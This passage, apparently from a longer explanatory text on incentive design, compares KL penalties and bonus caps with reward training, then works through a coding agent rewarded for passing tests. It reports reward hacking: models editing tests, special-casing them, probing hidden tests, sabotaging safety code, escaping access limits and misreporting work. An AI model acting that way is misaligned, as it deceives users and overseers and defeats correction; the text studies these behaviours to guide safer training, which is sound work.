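In He and colleagues' experiment with image generators, the KL penalty protected image quality but lowered the score on the rewarded check. Part of the lower score was a real loss, because users want the right number of objects in a picture. But without the penalty, the higher score would have come with worse-looking images.

Ackermann and colleagues ran a comparison in which the penalty did not lower performance on the independent measure. They trained Qwen models of three sizes to follow general instructions, using a reward model trained on the preferences of GPT-4.1-Nano, a small OpenAI model. They then asked GPT-4.1-Nano to compare the trained models' answers with reference answers. The table gives the percentage of comparisons each model won.

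| Training | 0.5 billion parameters | 1.5 billion | 3 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reward training | 12.8 | 20.6 | 26.3 |
| Reward with no limit | 12.8 | 21.7 | 44.2 |
| Reward with a KL penalty | 16.9 | 27.6 | 52.8 |
| Reward with gradient regularization | 18.5 | 29.2 | 59.2 |

The top row is the closest equivalent of a flat wage. Without reward training, the largest model won half as often as it did with a KL penalty. This agrees with Lambert, who writes that researchers tried for some time to replace training on human preferences with imitation of good examples, but repeatedly found that the best models needed both. For the smallest model, a reward with no limit brought no benefit, so weakening it did not reduce performance.

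These results make the limits look better than they are, for two reasons. First, Ackermann and colleagues searched for the best strength of each limit and used the win rate to decide when to stop training. A developer who can see only the reward model's score has no win rate to guide these choices and may choose a penalty that is much too strong or too weak. Second, GPT-4.1-Nano supplied both the verdicts and the preferences used to train the reward model, so the verdicts can reveal errors in how the reward model learned those preferences, but not faults in the preferences themselves.

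A limit clearly reduces real performance when the reward is hard to exploit. The KL penalty lowered the smallest model's score on school maths problems by eight points when a program checked the answers. Those points were correct answers that users would have wanted.

When a language model judged the answers instead, much of what the penalty removed was worthless. Without a limit, the judge's scores rose sharply while the smallest model's accuracy on the test problems peaked early. Even the checking program gave points for an answer's format as well as its correctness, and the format points were easier to earn. Compared with no limit, gradient regularization made the smallest model follow the format slightly less well but solve more problems.

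A limit is also a poor substitute for a good measure. The 1.5-billion-parameter model solved far fewer problems when trained on the judge's scores with a KL penalty than when trained on the program's checks with no limit. Gradient regularization closed much of this gap. In another test, the smallest model did as well with gradient regularization and a weak judge as with a stronger judge and no limit. Gradient regularization added only about 1 percent to the time per training step, because generating the answers takes far longer than updating the model.

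The effect of a limit on performance also depends on how long the developer would otherwise have trained. On a harder set of maths problems, training without a limit raised accuracy on the most difficult questions from 11.7 to 15.2 percent by step 250, but by step 1,000 it had fallen to 14.3 percent. With gradient regularization, it reached 16.2 percent. Ackermann and colleagues attribute the decline to reward hacking, with the model concentrating on easy questions. But accuracy fell in four of the five difficulty groups and rose by only 0.9 points in the easiest, so the model's overall score on these test questions probably fell too. Unstable training therefore seems a better explanation than reward hacking.

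### How far to weaken the reward

A principal should weaken a reward until the next small cut would lose as much value in measured output as it would add in neglected work. If the agent is human, she should first subtract the value of the effort he saves from the lost output, because she would have had to pay him for that effort.

In the earlier school example where the best bonus rate is 0.5, tested and untested teaching are each worth 1 per unit and compete for the teacher's effort. Cutting the rate by 0.03 reduces tested teaching by 0.04 units and increases untested teaching by 0.02 units. At a rate of 0.5, the cut also spares the teacher effort worth 0.02, so the total gain equals the loss. At a rate of 0.8, the same cut spares her effort worth 0.032, which brings the total gain to 0.052. This is more than the loss of 0.04, so the school should keep cutting the rate.

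A model needs no compensation for effort, so a developer can usually weigh only the neglected quality against the measured output. Whether the agent is a person or a model, adjusting the incentive rate in small steps can lead to the wrong rate if the agent responds in jumps, as the remodelling contractor does, so the principal should also try a rate of zero.

The gain in neglected quality is usually harder to estimate than the loss in output. The principal already measures output, but she has to arrange a special inspection to assess quality, and the agent may behave better if he knows about the inspection. Hong and colleagues kept their inspectors secret for this reason.

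Lapses in quality are often rare too, so she needs far more data to detect a change in them. Suppose a factory's managers want an 80 percent chance of detecting each effect of the bonus at the usual 5 percent significance level. If daily output varies by about a quarter of its average, as it did among the tree planters, they need about 40 worker-days under each pay system to detect a 16 percent rise in output. To detect a rise in defects from 1.2 to 1.6 percent, they need to inspect about 13,500 items under each system.

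Some harm, such as a clock that stops after a year, also appears too late for a short trial to detect. Even with a perfect count of defects, the principal may not know how much each one costs her. These difficulties tend to bias the comparison towards strong rewards, because the output lost under weak incentives is easy to see, while the improvement in quality may look like noise. The measure can add to this bias if some of the output it counts is worthless, as many of the points under the Kenyan formula were.

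A principal who cannot value the neglected quality can still work out how valuable it would have to be to justify a weaker reward. Suppose a factory makes 100 items without a bonus and 116 with one, and each item can have only one defect. At the average rates in the Chinese factories, the number of defects rises from 1.2 to about 1.9. Ignoring the cost of the bonus, the 16 extra items are worth having unless a defect costs at least about 25 times the value of an item. A badly packed clock probably does not cost that much, but a burglar alarm that fails might.

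A developer can make the same comparison. If a KL penalty causes eight more wrong answers in every hundred, she needs to ask whether the faults it prevents in those hundred would do more harm than the eight wrong answers.

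## Keeping incentives weak under competition

A principal may work out the best incentive strength for her agents and still be unable to keep it. If a rival pays a higher bonus, her most productive agents may leave, and she will be paying the rest a salary she set for a more productive group.

### Firms competing for talent

Bénabou and Tirole model this problem in *Bonus Culture* (2015). A worker puts effort b into a measured task, such as sales, and effort a into an unmeasured one, such as helping colleagues. His talent θ, which only he knows, also adds to his measured output. He earns y(θ + b) + z, where y is the bonus rate and z is a fixed salary. He is not paid for the unmeasured task, but he gets satisfaction va from doing it.

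In the simplest version, his effort costs him a²/2 + b²/2 + γab, and the tasks compete if γ is positive. He therefore chooses

a = (v − γy)/(1 − γ²) and b = (y − γv)/(1 − γ²).

If a unit of effort is worth A to the firm on the unmeasured task and B on the measured one, the best bonus rate is B − γA. This is the value of the measured work minus the value of the work it displaces, as in Holmstrom and Milgrom's formula.

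Suppose A and B are both 1, γ is 0.5 and v is 0.55, so the best rate is 0.5. Talented workers have a θ of 0.5 and the others have a θ of 0.2. Many firms compete for them, so each firm pays a worker everything it earns from him. If firms could recognize talent, they would pay everyone a rate of 0.5, with a salary of 0.80 for talented workers and 0.65 for the rest. But they cannot, so any worker could claim the higher salary by saying he was talented. To deter the others, firms make talented workers' pay depend more on output.

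| Contract for a talented worker | Bonus rate | Salary | Unmeasured effort | Measured effort | Surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firms can recognize talent | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 1.235 |
| Firms cannot recognize talent | 0.80 | 0.44 | 0.20 | 0.70 | 1.175 |

A rate of 0.8 is just high enough that a less talented worker gains nothing by switching from his own contract to this one. It also halves the talented worker's effort on the unmeasured task.

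The firms could avoid this loss by offering everyone the same contract. If a quarter of workers are talented, a rate of 0.5 and a salary of about 0.69 would break even and produce the highest possible surplus. But a rival could then offer the contract in the bottom row. Talented workers would move, because that contract is worth 1.175 to them and the shared one only 1.12. The others would stay, because moving would make them worse off, and their employers would lose about 0.04 on each of them. The shared contract is better for workers as a whole, but a firm that kept offering it alone would lose money.

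An employer with no rivals distorts incentives in the opposite direction from competition. She weakens the bonus of less talented workers so that talented ones gain less by pretending to be like them. In the example, she pays the less talented a rate of 0.425, and the average loss per worker is 0.003, compared with 0.015 under competition. But competition would do better if the unmeasured work were worth less than about a third as much as the measured work, and would produce the ideal result if the unmeasured work were worth nothing. In a version where changing employers is costly for workers, Bénabou and Tirole show that surplus is highest at an intermediate level of competition.

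The model works only if talented workers are fairly scarce. In the example, no set of contracts would be stable if they made up more than about 43 percent of the workforce. The model also requires that firms have no measure of the unmeasured task, not even a noisy one. If they have a noisy measure, competition strengthens the reward for both tasks, and effort on the task with the noisier measure may even rise.

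Bénabou and Tirole note that the share of American jobs with performance pay rose from 38 percent in the 1970s to 45 percent in the 1990s, while executives' skills became more transferable between companies. That fits their model, but better measurement of output could also explain the rise in performance pay.

### Who can commit to a weak incentive

*Incentives in Markets, Firms and Governments* (Acemoglu, Kremer and Mian, 2004) reaches a similar conclusion in a model where teachers get no bonus for test scores. Parents hire teachers and judge their ability by their pupils' past scores. A teacher with good scores can charge more the next year, so she has a strong incentive to raise them. She can do so by teaching well or by drilling pupils for the test, but the drilling adds nothing to what they learn.

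Suppose effort e on either activity raises scores by 2√e. If the teacher's future pay rises by the full value of a higher score, she puts one unit of effort into each activity. Pupils gain 2, her effort costs 2, and the surplus is zero. If her pay rises by only half that value, she puts a quarter of a unit into each, and the surplus is 0.5. The weaker incentive is better, but a competitive market will not provide it, because parents will always pay more for a teacher who seems more able.

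A school can weaken each teacher's incentive to raise scores by having teachers work in teams and publishing only the team's average, so that each teacher gets only part of the credit for the improvement she produces. But the owner profits when the school's scores rise, so if he knows who raised the average, he has a reason to reward that teacher privately, and parents cannot see whether he does. If he observes each teacher's results as well as a parent could in an open market, incentives are as strong as they were without the school. A larger team weakens incentives only if the owner's information about each teacher is poor enough.

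Acemoglu and colleagues give three reasons why a government might do better.

- If voters don't think a politician's ability affects test scores, she gains nothing by inflating them.
- If they do, they still find it hard to tell her ability from luck. Parents can allow for a difficult exam by comparing private schools, but voters have no rival school system for comparison.
- A politician may lose office for reasons unrelated to schools, so she cares less about future rewards for good scores.

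The second reason depends on monopoly, which a private company could have too. Incentives can also become too weak if luck has a very large effect on test scores or if politics is unstable.

Acemoglu and colleagues present evidence that strong incentives distort teaching, but some of it weakens the case for relying on governments to keep incentives weak. After Chicago's public schools came under stronger incentives, researchers found more test-specific teaching and more cheating by teachers. A government that can commit to weak incentives may still choose strong ones. The paper's example of Chile's private pension funds fits the theory better. The funds' administrative costs were much higher than those of well-managed public systems, mostly because the funds spent so much on advertising and on sales agents who persuaded customers to switch.

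### The cap on bankers' bonuses

A legal limit could solve the problem in Bénabou and Tirole's model because it binds every firm. If a regulator capped the bonus rate at 0.5 in the example, no rival could lure away talented workers with a rate of 0.8, and the shared contract would survive. They warn that a cap can do harm if firms switch to other rewards, such as easier terms for quitting or freedom to take outside work. Under some conditions, any cap then makes matters worse. A small tax on total pay always helps in their model, because it reduces what a less talented worker gains by pretending to be talented.

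The European Union introduced a cap of this kind in 2013. It limited bonuses for bankers whose work could put the bank at risk to the amount of their fixed pay, or twice that if shareholders agreed. As Personnel Today (2023) pointed out, the rule limited the ratio of bonus to fixed pay, not the bonus itself, so a bank could pay a larger bonus by raising the salary.

Colonnello, Koetter and Wagner (2023), in *Compensation Regulation in Banking*, found that banks made up for the cap with higher fixed pay, and found no reduction in risk-taking, though they call their evidence "only suggestive". In an earlier version (2018), they reported that numerous results pointed to more risk, and suggested that a guaranteed salary insures an executive against the consequences of a bad bet. By contrast, the European Commission's *Study on the remuneration provisions applicable to credit institutions and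 investment firms* (2016) rated the cap as effective, along with rules that delay bonuses or let banks cancel them.

The United Kingdom removed the cap on 31 October 2023. The Financial Conduct Authority, one of the two regulators responsible, explained in *PS23/15* (2023) that it wanted more of bankers' pay to be subject to its other rules on incentives. It also listed the growth of fixed pay among the cap's unintended consequences.

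Fixed pay can rise even when the cap works. In the example, a successful cap raises a talented worker's salary from 0.44 to 0.69 because the firm has to replace the lost bonus. A better test of the cap is whether bankers took more care over things that did not affect their bonuses, such as losses that would appear years later.

*The Effect of Unlimiting Bankers' Incentive Pay on Bank's Risk Profile* (De Angelis, Doshi and colleagues, 2025) compares British banks with EU banks, which were still under the cap. After the announcements that the cap would end, British banks showed no significant increase in credit risk or in the risk of extreme losses. However, their shares became more sensitive to the overall market, by about 16 percent of the average, and they later borrowed more relative to their own capital. Their senior managers' total pay rose by about 17 percent relative to pay at the EU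 banks in 2024, almost entirely through bonuses, while fixed pay did not change. The British banks' market value did not rise, although critics of the cap had expected it to.

De Angelis and colleagues think that fiercer competition for staff cancelled out the benefit of more flexible pay. This fits Bénabou and Tirole's model, but their study uses only one year of pay data. Executives with influence over their own pay might also have used the change to raise it. Stricter capital rules since the financial crisis may explain why extreme risks did not grow. The comparison is still better than those from 2014, when the cap restricted few banks outside Britain and the euro crisis was still affecting many of those banks.

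Governments also compete for banks. Opponents of the cap had argued that it made London less attractive to global banks. The European Commission has since proposed lighter pay rules for the same group of bankers as part of a plan to make EU banks more competitive. According to Mondaq's *European Commission Unveils Reform Agenda For EU Bank Competitiveness*, the detailed legislation is due in early 2027.

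### Reasoning models without a KL penalty

Bénabou and Tirole's mechanism has no direct counterpart in training, because a language model does not choose its developer. The competition between schools is a closer analogy. Customers judge developers partly by benchmark scores, which a developer can raise by making a model better or by training it narrowly for the benchmark. Customers cannot see the reward or the KL coefficient, so they have no more reason to believe a developer's promise of restraint than the parents have to believe the school's owner.

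Some developers have published methods for training reasoning models without the KL penalty, but the reasons they give are mostly technical. Yu, Zhang and colleagues, at ByteDance and Tsinghua University, dropped it in *DAPO* (2025). They argued that a model learning to reason at length will move far from its starting behaviour anyway, so the penalty was unnecessary. They based the reward on whether the final answer was correct, because this was harder to hack than a reward model. They still limited how far a single update could move the model, but loosened this limit so that rare tokens could become common faster.

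Yu and colleagues' 32-billion-parameter model scored 50 percent on the 2024 AIME, an American school mathematics competition, compared with 47 percent for an earlier DeepSeek method using the same starting model. They report how much several of their changes contributed to the score, but not the effect of removing the penalty, so the result does not show that removing it helped.

Liu, Chen and colleagues also argued in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) that the penalty keeps a model close to the kind of answers on which its reward model is accurate, whereas a program that checks answers by rule should be accurate on any answer. Leaving the penalty out also saves the memory and computation needed to run a second copy of the model. The French developer Mistral AI made a similar point about these savings in *Magistral* (2025), and had found that its model drifted a long way even with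 the penalty.

Researchers at Nvidia, however, kept the penalty for moving away from the reference policy in *ProRL* (2025) and periodically reset that policy, because this made very long training runs more stable. They suggested that the argument for dropping the penalty applies mainly to models that start reward training without first imitating good answers.

Rivalry may still have influenced these choices, since a cheaper method is worth more to a developer with competitors. But if competition were the main reason, we would expect developers to drop the penalty even where the reward is easy to exploit. These examples cannot show whether they do, because the methods that omit the penalty rely largely on automatic checks. The technical argument also holds only for what the check measures. A program that confirms a final answer remains accurate however far the model drifts, but it does not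 measure the clarity of the explanation, which the penalty might have protected.

### Developers' restraint in 2026

A change in Anthropic's policy on when to stop developing a model is a clear sign that competition weakens restraint. The company had pledged to pause if it lacked adequate safeguards, regardless of what its rivals were doing. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (February 2026) that Anthropic had dropped this pledge and would now pause only if it had a significant lead over its competitors.

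After its agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July, OpenAI paused some of its reinforcement learning for two weeks. It also held back its largest planned run until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (September 2026). In September, an agent in training got around a restriction on internet access, and OpenAI announced a much wider pause covering its most capable models. Reuters then reported, in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026), that the company had dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. The model had not reliably stayed within what it was authorized to do.

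On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He called for outside evaluators working inside AI companies, industry coordination on the pace of development, and international cooperation. Anthropic committed only to the evaluators, the one step a company can take alone. Sam Altman of OpenAI promised to do the same, and Elon Musk posted his agreement. Mark Zuckerberg implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, and pointed out that Meta had already delayed a model over safety and security concerns.

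On 29 September, six companies signed an accord at the White House on internal controls and outside auditors. NDTV Profit, in *'Robust Internal Control'* (September 2026), described it as voluntary and legally unenforceable. In Bénabou and Tirole's model, a bonus cap works because no rival can break it, an assurance the accord does not provide.

More hopefully, customers and the law may punish distorted behaviour enough to make restraint worthwhile. Sears abandoned its commissions for mechanics when officials prepared to close its repair shops. When users objected to an update that made GPT-4o flatter them, OpenAI withdrew it within days. A model that exceeds its authority could expose its developer to claims from the people it harms, so shelving GPT-6.1 Astra may have been in OpenAI's commercial interest.

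This works best for failures that someone notices and can trace to the developer. Customers may reward other kinds of failure. A user who prefers a confident answer will choose the model that gives one, just as a rater would, and may never learn that it was wrong. The pauses of 2026 mostly followed visible incidents or failed tests, so they are good evidence that a developer will hold back after an obvious failure, but much weaker evidence that it will give up benchmark points to protect a quality that neither it nor its customers measure.

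### Slowing down and weakening the reward

Pausing training doesn't weaken the incentive. Suppose a developer plans 1,000 training steps and stops for two weeks after step 400. If she then completes the remaining 600 with the same reward and KL coefficient, the final model will be as distorted as it would have been without the pause. If she abandons them, she reduces the incentive strength to about two fifths of the planned level, by the same rule that links early stopping to the KL penalty. Delaying the release of a finished model protects users in the meantime, but it doesn't change the model's training either.

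A pause gives the developer time to improve the reward, isolate a grader or remove a dangerous permission. It is useful to the extent that she makes such changes before resuming. She can also weaken the reward without delaying the run, by raising the KL coefficient.

An agreement to slow down is also easier for rivals to monitor than an agreement to train gently. Competitors can see that a company has not released a model, and may hear that a large run has stopped, but they cannot see the KL coefficient it uses in training. Evaluators inside a company could monitor both agreements if the company lets them read the reward code and training settings as well as test the finished model.

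## A coding agent rewarded for passing tests, worked through

Suppose a developer is training a language model to fix bugs and add features in existing software. For each task, the model reads a description, edits the files and writes a short report for the user. It earns a reward of 1 if all the automated tests pass and 0 otherwise. The developer also wants readable, secure code and an honest report, but the reward measures none of these.

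### What coding models do to tests

Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) built *ImpossibleBench* to measure how often models cheat. They altered the tests in two coding benchmarks to contradict the task descriptions, then told the models to follow the descriptions and leave the tests alone, so a model could pass only by breaking its instructions. On tasks from real software projects, GPT-5 passed 76 percent of the time when one expected value in the tests was wrong, and 54 percent when two tests contradicted each other. On short, self-contained problems with one wrong value, it passed 2.9 percent of the time.

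Some models edited the tests. Others wrote code that recognized a test and returned the expected answer, created a value that compared as equal to any text, or counted calls to give a different answer the second time the same question came up.

Newer models still cheat. According to *Reward Hacking*, an outside summary of Anthropic's published safety findings, Claude Mythos Preview cheated on 37.5 percent of impossible coding problems, or 20 percent when a prompt discouraged it. Claude Opus 4.6 cheated on 45 percent without such a prompt and 37.5 percent with one. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, detected more cheating by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested in the same setup.

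Models are more likely to cheat on impossible tasks, so these rates are weak evidence of how they behave in ordinary work. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reports attempts to get around restrictions or misuse a service in fewer than 0.01 percent of monitored completions. Anthropic also found a surprising number of cases where the model confidently gave an answer it was unsure of, so a model's reports can mislead users even when nobody has tampered with a test.

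Cheating can also grow during training. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) rewarded small models for passing the test on an arithmetic puzzle, and let them edit both the puzzle and the test. Only two of eight models learned to cheat. The researchers then had the others imitate about 15,600 solutions from a stronger model, 1.2 percent of which cheated, before the same reward training. Afterward, one model with 7 billion parameters cheated 96 percent of the time, though some others still rarely did.

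The cheating also spread to ordinary coding problems, where it accounted for 38 percent of that model's passing solutions, up from 3 percent. Khalifa and colleagues also describe a November 2025 study by MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic, in which Claude models that had learned to cheat on coding tasks went on to cooperate with malicious users and sabotage safety-related code. The developer may therefore face worse problems than a few bad programs.

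### Which qualities compete with passing

Readable code can pass tests as easily as tangled code, so readability suffers only if the model's work is limited or it learns that a quick patch passes sooner. The effect on security is harder to predict. A check on user input may earn no reward, and may even cause a test that sends unusual input to fail.

Honest reporting conflicts with passing mainly when the model cannot solve the task, because admitting this earns 0 while a successful cheat earns 1. When Zhong and colleagues let models stop and ask for human help, cheating on contradictory tests fell from 54 to 9 percent for GPT-5 and from 49 to 12 percent for o3, another OpenAI model. Claude Opus 4.1's rate changed much less.

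The developer can have reviewers grade passing solutions for readability and security before and after a short training run, and again at the end of the full run in case any decline takes longer to appear.

### Whether to add a measure first

Adding more tests does not reliably help. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gave coding agents tests of individual features and held back tests that combined them. In a database task, adding some combined tests to the visible set cut the gap between visible and held-out pass rates from 35 to 9 points. In a compiler task the gap grew by 25 points, and in several other tasks it barely changed. Zhao and colleagues call this gap reward hacking, but weaker models had larger gaps and deliberate exploits were rare, so much of it may be due to a lack of skill, which more tests cannot fix.

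Better tests may also bring little benefit. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, trained a small model with either about three tests per task or about a hundred different ones. The larger set improved held-out performance by only 0.2 percentage points, and the data made a gain above 0.75 points unlikely. Reviewers could confirm that only about half of the programs that passed the smaller set but failed the larger one were wrong, so stricter tests are sometimes wrong too.

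A small audit before training can show where new tests are needed. Zhang sampled 16 solutions to each task from the starting model and looked for any that passed the original tests but failed the extra tests. The tasks with the most such solutions were mostly those where training later rewarded bad code.

The developer should first fix test errors that let the same wrong answer pass on many tasks. When Li and colleagues trained a tiny model on multiplication, stopping the checker from accepting one wrong answer everywhere led to higher accuracy than fixing an equal number of scattered errors. The difference was 8 points at the normal learning rate and 38 at a higher one.

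She could also add a style checker, a security scanner, and a program that compares the report with a log of the files the model changed. But a model can satisfy a style rule by splitting code into pointless short functions. If the style score rises and the reviewers' grades do not, she should remove the style checker from the reward.

### How strong to make the reward

Zhang's results support using a strong reward. Training had no KL penalty, yet the share of wrongly rewarded programs did not grow over 400 steps. However, the tasks were short, and the wrong programs looked like genuine mistakes that the starting model already made. Khalifa and colleagues' models had access to a cheat that worked on every puzzle, and some of the models stopped solving puzzles they could solve before.

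A model trained to the optimum under a KL penalty keeps the starting model's ratio of honest to cheating passes on each task, so the developer should examine the starting model before weakening the reward. When Khalifa and colleagues removed the cheating examples before the imitation stage, the 7-billion-parameter model hardly cheated during reward training and solved about 78 percent of the puzzles, more than with any other remedy they tried.

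Deducting part of the reward when the model tampered with the tests also worked fairly well, and needed only a program that compared files. A strict instruction not to change the tests stopped the cheating during training, but the model also stopped solving puzzles. Giving such instructions after training seems safer. On short problems with contradictory tests, Zhong and colleagues cut GPT-5's cheating from 92 to 1 percent with a stricter prompt, without a significant loss in performance on the normal problems, although o3 still cheated a third of the time.

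The reward is too strong if held-out performance falls while the training pass rate rises. If both are still rising when training ends, the developer can try a stronger reward or a longer run.

### Whether a cap or threshold changes anything

A pass/fail reward already has a cap, and lowering the top reward below 1 would only weaken the incentive.

The developer could instead require only 90 percent of the tests to pass. One faulty test would no longer force the model to choose between cheating and failing, but the model could leave out the hardest feature every time. If the same tests keep failing, she should restore the full requirement.

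She could also give the model a reward of 0.2 when it stops and explains why it cannot finish. A model that maximizes reward would then stop if its chance of passing was below 20 percent. But a cheat that always works still earns 1, so this helps only after she has blocked the easy cheats. If the model also stops on tasks that she knows it can solve, the reward for stopping is too high.

### What can go to different models

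Making code work and making it secure cannot be assigned to separate models, because the same lines have to do both. But a second model can tidy the code after it passes the tests, and a third can write the user's report from the log of changes. The split protects their work only if neither model shares the coder's training updates or is rewarded when the tests pass. Tidying can introduce new faults, so the developer has to run the tests again after it.

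She should also keep test-writing separate from the coder's reward. In Farquhar and colleagues' experiment, a model that wrote its own tests learned to make them easy.

A separate reviewer can stop some cheats before release. Two Claude models that Zhong and colleagues used as reviewers caught 86 to 89 percent of the cheating on short problems but only 42 to 65 percent on larger projects. In one case, the coder made a change that contradicted its task, and the reviewer accepted its explanation that the change was for "backward compatibility". This is another reason for a reviewer to read the changes before the coder's account of them. If the reviewer misses many planted cheats, the developer should not rely on it to make up for a badly designed reward.

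### Which files and tools to close off

When Zhong and colleagues hid the tests, cheating fell almost to zero, but the models also solved fewer of the normal tasks. Letting the models read the tests but scoring their code with the original copies restored their performance on normal tasks. This reduced cheating most for Claude Opus 4.1, which cheated mainly by editing tests, but it did not stop models from writing code that recognized a test.

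Hiding the tests may not be enough. METR found that GPT-5.6 Sol put exploits in its intermediate submissions to extract information about hidden tests. The developer should run hidden tests on a separate machine and return as little information as possible to the agent.

She should also block access to published solutions. The coding-tool company Cursor reported that Claude Opus 4.8's score on a version of the SWE-bench coding benchmark fell from 91 to 82 percent under stricter conditions. The company said one of its own model's scores under the looser conditions reflected both coding ability and access to known fixes.

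If honest performance drops after she blocks something, she has probably removed something the model needed. If the model only switches to a different way of cheating, she has left that way open.

### Comparing combinations of remedies

The following numbers are invented. Half of the tasks are easy and half are hard. Before training, the model solves 50 percent of the easy tasks honestly and cheats on 0.1 percent. On the hard tasks, it solves 1 percent honestly and cheats on 1 percent. An honest solution is worth 1, an open failure 0, and a cheat that reaches a user −2.

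A weak reward multiplies the odds of passing each task by 10, and a strong one by 1,000. Closing off the test files makes cheats a tenth as common in the starting model. The separate reviewer stops 60 percent of cheats and raises no false alarms.

| Arrangement | Training pass rate | Honest solutions | Cheats that reach users | Average value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reward training, files open | 26% | 26% | 0.6% | 0.24 |
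| Weak reward, files open | 54% | 50% | 4% | 0.41 |
| Strong reward, files open | 98% | 74% | 24% | 0.26 |
| Strong reward, files open, separate reviewer | 98% | 74% | 10% | 0.55 |
| Weak reward, files closed | 50% | 50% | 0.5% | 0.49 |
| Strong reward, files closed | 96% | 92% | 4% | 0.83 |

The developer should choose the strong reward if the files are closed, and the weak one if they are open, unless she has a reviewer. The difference comes from the hard tasks. When the files are open, cheats and honest solutions to these tasks start out equally common, and a strong reward increases both. Closing the files first makes honest solutions ten times as common as cheats, so most of the solutions the strong reward adds are honest.

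The choice also depends on how much harm a cheat does. With the files open and no reviewer, the strong reward is better than the weak one only if a cheat does less than about 1.2 times as much harm as an honest solution does good. Closing the files raises that limit to about 11 times.

The example leaves out readability and security, and assumes that closing the files rules out no honest solutions. If it did rule some out, the developer could compare that loss with the gain from the stronger reward. She should also confirm that closing the files has made the cheats rare before she strengthens the reward, because if the restriction fails, she would get the result in the third row of the table.

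### Checking that the remedies worked

She cannot use the training pass rate to judge whether she chose well, because in the table it is highest for two arrangements that are not the best. In one of Zhao and colleagues' runs, an agent produced a real compiler that passed 53 percent of the visible tests and 43 percent of the held-out ones. The search program then ranked above it a 2,900-line table of stored answers that passed 97 percent of the visible tests and none of the held-out ones.

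The developer therefore needs held-out tests that never affect the reward. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) uses this arrangement, with one evaluator to reward four models over 500 training steps and a stricter one only for auditing. She should run both sets of tests on the same tasks at regular intervals and plot the gap between the pass rates. The held-out tests may be harder, so some gap at the start is normal, and she should look for a change in its size. Suppose the pass rates on the rewarded and held-out tests go from 40 and 35 percent to 80 and 74, then to 92 and 70. The gap has grown from 5 points to 6, then to 22, so she should go back to the middle version and find out what the later one learned.

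Tests will still miss much of what she cares about. Reviewers should grade a sample of passing solutions for readability and security, and check each report against the log, without knowing which version of the model they are reviewing. If they find no cheats in 300 randomly chosen solutions, she can be about 95 percent confident that fewer than 1 percent of solutions contain cheats they would recognize. She can also add a few impossible tasks, where any pass is a cheat.

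She should decide in advance how to count cheats. METR estimated the length of tasks, in human working time, that GPT-5.6 Sol could complete with a 50% success rate. The estimate was about 11 hours if cheats counted as failures and more than 270 hours if they counted as successes.

As when choosing β, she should confirm the final choice on tests she has not used before. A fall in detected cheating is not enough by itself. METR warns that future models that misbehave much less often may have learned to avoid detection. The fall is more convincing if the model also does better on the unused tests and reviewers who examine its work closely find no new kind of cheating.
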